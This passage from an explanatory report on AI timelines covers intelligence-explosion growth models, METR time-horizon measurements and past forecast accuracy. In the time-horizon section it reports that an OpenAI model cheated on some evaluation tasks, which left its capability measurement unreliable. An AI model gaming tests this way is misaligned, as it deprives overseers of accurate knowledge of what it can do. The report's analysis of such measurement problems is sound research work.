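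AI Impacts got similar answers in its 2022 survey. The median researcher gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of HLMI, and the median date for HLMI was 2060. The median researcher also thought an argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, was about as likely to be broadly right as wrong. So as recently as 2022, AI researchers typically expected superintelligence later than 2050.

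### How the expected gap has shrunk

The Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asks how long superintelligence would take to follow the weaker of the site's two AGI milestones. The median forecast was 42 months in November 2024, 33 months in October 2025 and 28 months by July 2026. The July 2026 quartiles were 8 months and nearly ten years, so forecasters gave a gap of ten years or more slightly less than a 25% chance.

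Adding 28 months to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the date the same site then gave for its stronger AGI question. A superintelligence should be able to pass the stronger question's exams, so the two forecasts are hard to reconcile. The mismatch may arise because the stronger question requires a robot and a public announcement, and because more than five times as many people have answered it. It is a good reason not to rely on any date calculated by adding two medians.

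The AI Futures Project's dates have moved further. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now put superintelligence in 2034. At the time, Eli Lifland estimated a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within one year of an automated coder and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three years. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared events with the group's scenario, in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At the slower pace they measured, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

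The team's latest date for a superhuman AI researcher is 2027. If Lifland's earlier odds still hold, that date implies that superintelligence is more likely than not by about 2030. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself. In that model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can sustain runaway growth. Most of the disagreement about the gap is over whether it can.

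### The feedback argument

Good gave the basic argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and those could do the same. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the century, a prediction the website Boys Who Cried AI lists as failed. The missed date doesn't refute the argument, because nobody has yet built the machine it starts with.

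Good's reasoning leaves out the important possibility that the next improvement may be harder to find, even though a better designer helps. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky treated this as a question about the returns on using intelligence to create more intelligence. Growth economists have an equation that makes the question precise, and Davidson's earlier models of AI progress use a version of it.

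Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much developers can get out of a given amount of computing power, and let L be the amount of research effort. In suitable units, the equation is

growth rate of S = L^λ · S^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

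While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, L rises in proportion to S, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with S turns the growth rate into S^(λ−β). Every time S doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

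Suppose the first doubling takes six months and λ exceeds β by 0.3. Each later doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the one before, so the second takes just under five months and the third about four. However many doublings there are, their total time stays under 32 months. Taken literally, the equation gives infinitely good software at 32 months. Real software would reach physical limits first, but most of the improvement would still come rapidly near the end.

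If β exceeds λ by 0.3 instead, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. Software still improves without limit, but more and more slowly. The effect of this slowdown depends on how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence, as the totals below show.

| Doublings of S needed | λ − β = 0.3 | λ = β | λ − β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (8 times better) | 15 months | 18 months | 22 months |
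| 5 (32 times better) | 21 months | 30 months | 47 months |
| 10 (about 1,000 times better) | 28 months | 5 years | 15 years |

If reaching superintelligence takes only three doublings, it arrives within two years whether or not growth runs away. If it takes ten, runaway growth brings it more than twelve years sooner. Nobody has measured how many doublings are needed, and people who argue about intelligence explosions often pay less attention to that number than to the exponents.

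The exponents aren't well known either. On AXRP, Lifland explained how the AI Futures Project estimates the benefit side. The group surveys people about how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than the median ones at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill it calls research taste. It then assumes that AI will pass through the human range of research taste at a speed similar to what was seen in other fields. For the cost side, it fits its model to the history of AI progress.

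With these inputs, AI Futures Project found in December 2025 that runaway growth from better research taste alone was possible but not the typical result. In its median case, each doubling of the speedup that AI gives to research took 20% longer than the last, close to the slowing case in the table. In 38% of its simulations, successive doublings got faster. In the model the group had used for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. The newer model also lets the supply of chips grow, so progress can stay fast even when the feedback from software weakens.

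### Whether chips would hold AI researchers back

The equation above includes only researchers, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A company whose AI can suddenly do the work of a million engineers doesn't also have a million times as many chips. Ege Erdil is among the best-known proponents of this objection.

A fixed supply of chips can prevent runaway growth. With λ = 1 and β = 0.7, growth in the example runs away. But if research effort depends equally on the number of researchers and the number of chips, and the chips are fixed, effort rises only with the square root of S. The exponent then falls from 0.3 to −0.2, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last instead of 19% less time. If researchers can't substitute for chips at all beyond some point, effort hits a ceiling and growth slows even more.

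The AI Futures Project accepts much of this about coding. Lifland told AXRP that, in the group's model, unlimited coding labor would speed up software progress by at most about 15 times, because the company would still choose the same experiments and run them on the same chips. He expects the gains from better research taste to level off later. If AI gets five times better at picking experiments, it learns five times as much from the same chips. *TasteVal* offers some early evidence that AI can do this, at least where feedback is quick. Research taste must have a ceiling too, as Lifland acknowledges, but nobody knows where it is.

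Kokotajlo and colleagues had another reply. For *AI 2027*, they asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI assistants but no additional chips. Most said somewhat faster. The team argued that such modest gains compound and lead to superintelligence in about a year. But whether the gains would compound is the point in dispute, because the second round would have to come from the same chips as the first.

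Past data can't easily settle the matter. Davidson and Tom Houlden based their estimate of a software intelligence explosion mainly on how quickly developers have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Developers achieved those savings while their stock of chips was growing rapidly. Some of the savings that seem to come from clever research may therefore come from running more experiments, which would make λ, the return on effort alone, lower than it appears. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic shows at most that the supply of chips has not yet prevented AI from speeding up research, not what would happen if AI labor grew a hundredfold on the same hardware.

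### Data, training runs and the last few tasks

Some knowledge takes a long time to acquire, however clever the researcher. An AI can test a new training method in hours, but it may need months to learn whether a drug or a sales strategy works. Lifland thinks modeling data separately would push dates "a bit" later, mainly if AI-generated training data proves a poor substitute for real data.

This objection seems stronger against superintelligence than against a superhuman AI researcher. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, whereas superintelligence requires a large lead at virtually all cognitive tasks, many of which concern the physical world or other people. AI Futures Project calls its own conversion from skill at AI research to general ability very rough. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce an extraordinary programmer some years before an extraordinary surgeon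 or diplomat, unless general reasoning makes up for missing experience. Human experts transfer skills between fields, but they usually need much retraining.

The Irish Examiner quoted Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist, on the "enormous inertia in the real world" that will delay complete change in society. This inertia is a sound reason to expect hospitals and ministries to adopt AI slowly, but it has less bearing on when superintelligence first exists, because one company could build it while most of the economy carries on as before.

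Training also takes time, because a new idea improves an AI only after the company trains a model with it, and the largest training runs last for months. The AI Futures Project left this out of its model until August 2026, when Lifland and colleagues added it and found a somewhat slower path to superintelligence. One of them, Brendan Halstead, also allowed for unforeseen delays. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months between an automated coder and AI that matches top experts.

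Another objection is that the tasks AI can't yet do will limit how much it speeds up research. If AI makes 90% of research work instantaneous and people still do the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research becomes only ten times faster. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE account for this by dividing research into many tasks and estimating how much more effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) AI needs to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. A long tail of hard tasks would delay the start of the feedback process, which requires AI to do the whole job. But once AI matches top experts at virtually everything, few such tasks can be left. So this objection is mostly a reason to expect AGI later, and only a weak reason to expect a longer gap after it.

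### What a gap of 10 to 20 years would require

In the slowing case above, with a first doubling of six months, there is time for about 8 doublings in ten years and about 11 in twenty. For superintelligence to take ten to twenty years to follow AGI, it would have to require software roughly 300 to 2,300 times better than the first AGI's. That is possible, but ideas would also have to get harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them, and additional chips would have to do little to make up for it.

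The condition about chips may be the hardest to meet. AI companies are still buying far more chips each year, and AI that matched top experts could help to design and manufacture them. Halstead thinks that allowing for this would make it "quite unlikely" for AI to take more than five years to get from automated coding to matching top experts. He was describing an earlier stage, but AI that already matched top experts would be better at automating factories. A long gap would also need some obstacle to the factories, such as scarce electricity or slow construction.

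A gap of 10 or 20 years between AGI and superintelligence is much easier to explain if the AGI is weaker. An AI with typical human abilities might appear in 2030 and need several years to match the best experts across all fields. If real-world experience then proved slow to gather, superintelligence might not follow until the 2040s. Müller and Bostrom's respondents were imagining something close to this, since their starting point was AI that matches a typical human in most professions. But if AGI means AI that matches top experts, 2050 looks late for superintelligence, assuming AGI arrives in the early 2030s and development continues at full speed.

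Governments could also create the gap deliberately. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the US and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open about their work and spread power among more companies and countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint system of AI regulation as the plan's central element.

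In the scenario that Rodriguez and Cox describe when introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a verified agreement bans runaway intelligence explosions and leaves ten years for making AI safe. The agreement doesn't pause AI as a whole. The economy still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans are in paid work. People would spend most of the decade living with what many definitions would count as AGI.

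A stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. Because the two countries don't trust each other, much of the plan is about how each would verify the other's compliance. The plan has no target year, and the limits would stay until development could proceed safely.

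No such agreement exists. If governments did adopt a plan like *AI 2040* and superintelligence arrived in 2040, today's forecasts that assume full-speed development would look too early, even if they had been right about how fast the technology could advance.

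## Whether measured progress is on track for these dates

Progress is on track for AGI in the 2030s if some measured trend, extended at a realistic pace, reaches a certain level by then and an AI at that level would be an AGI. Extending a trend is mostly arithmetic, although people disagree about the pace. It's harder to tell whether an AI at that level would be an AGI, because every current measure covers only part of what AGI requires.

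### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters most often extend METR's time horizon, which rates an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates. It then runs an AI six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time:

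chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%. It is a quarter of the 50% horizon if k is 1, and a smaller fraction if k is less than 1.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has even odds on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

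The longest measured 50% horizon more than doubled at the start of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

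Cheating by models has made the measurements less reliable. In June METR said it had no robust figure for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had cheated on some tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out in November and added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

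### Extending the trend

From 2019 through 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. More recently, they have doubled about every four months. METR finds very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, so the same doubling times can be used for both.

Suppose the best model's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in April 2026. Reaching 167 hours, a working month, would take log₂(167 ÷ 3.1) = 5.75 doublings, or 23 months at the faster pace and 40 months at the slower one. The table repeats the calculation for longer tasks, including a working year, the level Kokotajlo chose in April for an automated coder, and three years, the level he had used before.

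| 80% time horizon | Doublings needed | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | Early 2028 | August 2029 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | Spring 2029 | Autumn 2031 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | Late 2029 | Summer 2032 |

These dates depend more on the choice of target and pace, which moves them by years, than on plausible errors in the human timings, which move them by months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a timing error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR timed stronger professionals on the harder tasks,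 a possible bias that remains untested.

Some doublings in the trend may also have been easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. Models could therefore progress from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks without improving much, and a doubling time estimated partly from that range may be too short for longer tasks.

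METR extends the time-horizon trend as an exponential because that fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It has seen no slowdown that would suggest a ceiling, but a curve that later levels off also looks exponential early on, so the good fit doesn't rule one out. Other forecasters expect each doubling to come faster than the last. Lifland and colleagues cite strong disagreement about this as one reason they now put less weight on time horizons.

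### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that progress has sped up comes from an eleven-week investigation METR carried out inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

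Much of the published case depends on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Anthropic has its own version, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

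METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's conclusions may therefore have better support than the published figures provide, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

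Another, less certain calculation points the same way. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that if this code is as good and as concise as the old code, coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher can get done. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, doubling each researcher's output would not double the pace of progress, because experiments also need chips.

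AI progress has sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that three of its four measures of capability had accelerated around the time the first reasoning models appeared, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. The fourth, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), thinks the speedup at Anthropic may be the same one OpenAI had earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on ECI in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025. Each company's pace has doubled once, perhaps because of large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its successes. This account would explain the lower figure of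 1.4 for all developers, because OpenAI's models had already sped up during the earlier period.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A change in training method would make progress faster but steady, whereas AI that speeds up its own development should make progress keep accelerating. The published record since October 2025 is too short and noisy to tell the two apart, although including internal models helps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the underlying rate, but that the internal models rule this out.

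The speedup matters for the dates even if its cause is uncertain. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that if AI labor didn't produce the faster progress, then ordinary research effort must be producing more progress than expected. Either way, the automation of AI research looks closer than it did.

### From a doubled pace to forecasts for 2027

If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, AI alone has made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. This surprised the AI Futures Project. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had its most aggressive forecast, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

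| What they extended | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, at its recent rate of improvement | July or September 2027 |
| How much Anthropic's staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing speedup that each extra ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

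The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them draw on data from Anthropic and several rely on what its employees believe about their own productivity. One mistake could therefore affect most of the table. The full model also gives a later date if the simulations must match a speedup of only 1.2 times in May. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and it acknowledged that the modeling might contain errors.

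A simpler calculation from August shows how much depends on employees' reports. It assumes that AI's gain in coding speed, defined as the speedup minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that coders were working twice as fast with AI and that the gain doubled every five months. To reach the 20-fold speedup he expects of an automated coder, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

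Starting from the 4-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported, the same formula predicts the automated coder in September 2027. METR's experiment measured a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the formula predicts spring 2030. Disagreement over how useful AI is today therefore shifts the date by more than two and a half years, even with the same rate of growth.

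### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts, and is lower when the model gives more probability to the text that comes next. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

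Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the models' perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options they are choosing between) fell 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

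One ordinary explanation for a break like this is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes the widespread view that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It may then have applied two years of accumulated research at once, starting with a model code-named Spud around March 2026, and used computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. If it is right, the steep fall should ease once OpenAI has worked through the backlog.

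More general measures of capability don't show the same break. METR has suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work, a difference that a test of predicting the next piece of text doesn't measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that this is only a hypothesis, from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

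Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what models learn from the reinforcement learning that follows. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives Anthropic's own loss curve, says this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Lower loss usually means a stronger starting point for that stage. But nobody knows what loss an AGI would have, so extending the loss curve doesn't give a date for AGI.

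### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's figures for its own research come closer to measuring real work. Its agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026, double the 23% that OpenAI estimated for March. METR's curve gives a rough way to project this trend. On that kind of curve, the logarithm of the odds of success rises at a steady rate. The odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in those seven months, and at the same logarithmic rate they would reach 4, an 80% success rate, in about August 2027.

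That would be about sixteen months after AI reached 80% on METR's tasks of similar length, if the starting point of 3.1 hours is right. With only two measurements, the estimate is very rough. The mix of tasks may also have changed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers give agents increasingly complex work, which would hide some of the improvement. But researchers may also have learned which tasks suit agents, which would exaggerate the improvement.

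In the same September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 46% success rate on much shorter tasks, because an agent can complete some tasks of several days and still fail at about half of those that take an afternoon. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its measures of coding and experiments suggest, and in November it still described people as central to AI development, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

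The writer Ramez Naam argues that company data like these show that the popular charts are misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the 80% time horizons implied by benchmarks with those for real work at two AI companies. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizon projected in *AI 2027* was more than 110 times as long as either company's. He also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

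This is a serious objection to treating benchmark horizons as a measure of what AI can do at work, but a weaker one to AGI in the 2030s. A fixed gap of 33 times amounts to about five doublings, which delays a given level by 20 months at the faster pace and 35 months at the slower one. The working month in the table above would then arrive between late 2029 and mid-2032. Naam's benchmark horizons are also estimates converted from ECI scores, in a range where METR considers its own measurements unreliable. A widening gap would be a much stronger objection, because the horizon for real work would then double more slowly, but four months of data from one company is too little to show that the gap is widening.

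### Whether a long time horizon would mean AGI

METR warns that a long time horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a job. The people it times are new to each task, and an employee who knows the project would often be much faster. Its tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and also when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

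Horizons also vary by field. METR found similar exponential growth outside software but very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a definition requires AI to do virtually everything, the slowest field determines when AI meets it. Suppose AI's horizon in that field is a thousandth of its horizon in software, or ten doublings behind, and grows at the same rate. Its 80% horizon there would reach a working month in mid-2031 if horizons double every four months, or mid-2035 if they double every seven.

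Those dates fit AGI in the 2030s well, but they depend on untested choices. A working month may be too short a threshold, because people hold jobs for years and learn as they go, and completing separate month-long tasks, however many, doesn't show that an AI can do that. It may also be too long, because a company could divide most large projects into shorter pieces and have AI manage the division. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite horizon corresponds even to an automated coder, a much narrower milestone than AGI.

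Models' poor judgment could end the trend altogether. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Developers can't easily apply it to choosing a research direction, because success is hard to define and may take months to appear. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that these shortfalls were no surprise.

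AI does show good judgment on some tasks, however. The best model in *TasteVal* chose and planned experiments better than human experts did, although the tasks gave quick feedback. Slow feedback may therefore be a larger obstacle than judgment itself. If so, progress on tasks with slow feedback will depend on whether skill learned from tasks with quick feedback carries over. The trend in time horizons is almost no evidence of that either way, because METR built most of its tasks to be easy to score.

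None of these measures involves a robot, so extending them gives no date for definitions of AGI that include physical work. Robots are still much worse at physical work than AI is at desk work, so AGI that requires both will probably arrive later than any date in the tables above.

### Why the economy has hardly changed

No major economy has yet seen a large rise in growth or unemployment that is clearly due to AI, though one might expect such a rise if AI were close to doing most desk work. Sceptics take this as evidence that benchmarks measure well-defined problems and leave out much of what workers do.

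The statistics are strong evidence that today's AI can't simply replace most office workers at low cost. They are weaker evidence about the next few years, because a fast-growing effect is hard to detect until shortly before it becomes large. If AI added 0.1% to a country's output this year and that contribution grew fivefold each year, it would be 0.5% next year, which economists could easily mistake for ordinary fluctuations, and 12.5% two years after that.

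Revenue shows the growth earlier. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But the two largest companies each grew at a fairly steady rate, OpenAI by 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic by about 10-fold. Total growth sped up mainly because Anthropic came to account for more of the revenue. It is uncertain whether Anthropic can keep growing that fast now that it is so much bigger. Revenue is also an imperfect guide to economic benefit, because competition can push prices far below what the AI is worth to customers, while some customers are still paying for experiments that may not work out.

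Slow adoption could also keep economic growth normal for some years after an AI met the definition of HLMI or LEAP's definition of AGI, since neither definition depends on how widely people use the AI.

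## How past forecasts of AI have scored

Groups that forecast AI's progress in the past five years have mostly underestimated it, while the best-known individual predictions, which go back to the 1950s, mostly overestimated it. People who think AGI will come sooner than forecast tend to cite the groups, and those who think it will come later tend to cite the individuals. Weighing the two records requires knowing who made each forecast, what it was about and why people remember it.

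### An early surprise in mathematics

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, offered prizes to experienced forecasters for predicting AI's scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by June 2025. At the end of June 2022, Google announced Minerva, a language model that solved 50%, three years earlier than the forecasters expected.

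People mostly remember the contest for MATH, its largest error, but its other errors were smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, AI beat the forecast by about ten percentage points. On a test of image classifiers using pictures altered to fool them, AI improved slightly less than the forecasters expected.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was much broader. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022, including superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

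Four of those questions were about AI benchmarks and contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
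| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results were better than the forecasters expected. Minerva's score on MATH was public for most of the tournament, so many of them could have learned from one large surprise, but they still underestimated the next. The four errors are not independent, though. The Olympiad result is the hardest to put down to chance, because superforecasters gave it a 2.3% probability, and events with that probability should happen about once in 43 tries.

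The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so their underestimates of AI progress did not come from a general habit of underestimating technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much.

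The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend formula. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

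More of the questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025 by people who follow AI closely

AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, surveyed 421 people about how AI would progress in 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). The respondents came mostly through the site's newsletter and its posts on X, and nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what had happened by the end of 2025.

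| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Level at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
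| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On benchmarks, these forecasters did far better than those in the XPT. Two of their median forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. They also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. For each benchmark, about 130 to 150 people gave an 80% interval, and 70% to 87% of those intervals contained the result.

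The near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, people who had answered before the announcement had a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was below 24%. Those who answered afterwards tended to guess too high, and the two errors offset each other in the overall median.

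Respondents underestimated revenue more than any other measure. The survey's starting figure for revenue was several months old, which explains some of the error. Starting from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% intervals for revenue contained the true figure. Respondents also expected about three times as much public concern about technology as there was.

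Respondents also somewhat underestimated how quickly AI would become more dangerous. OpenAI rates how much its models could add to various risks. Respondents gave a 60% chance that its rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI later raised all three ratings.

Respondents who scored well on these questions did not expect AGI notably earlier or later than the rest. Those who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

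### The expert panel's forecasts

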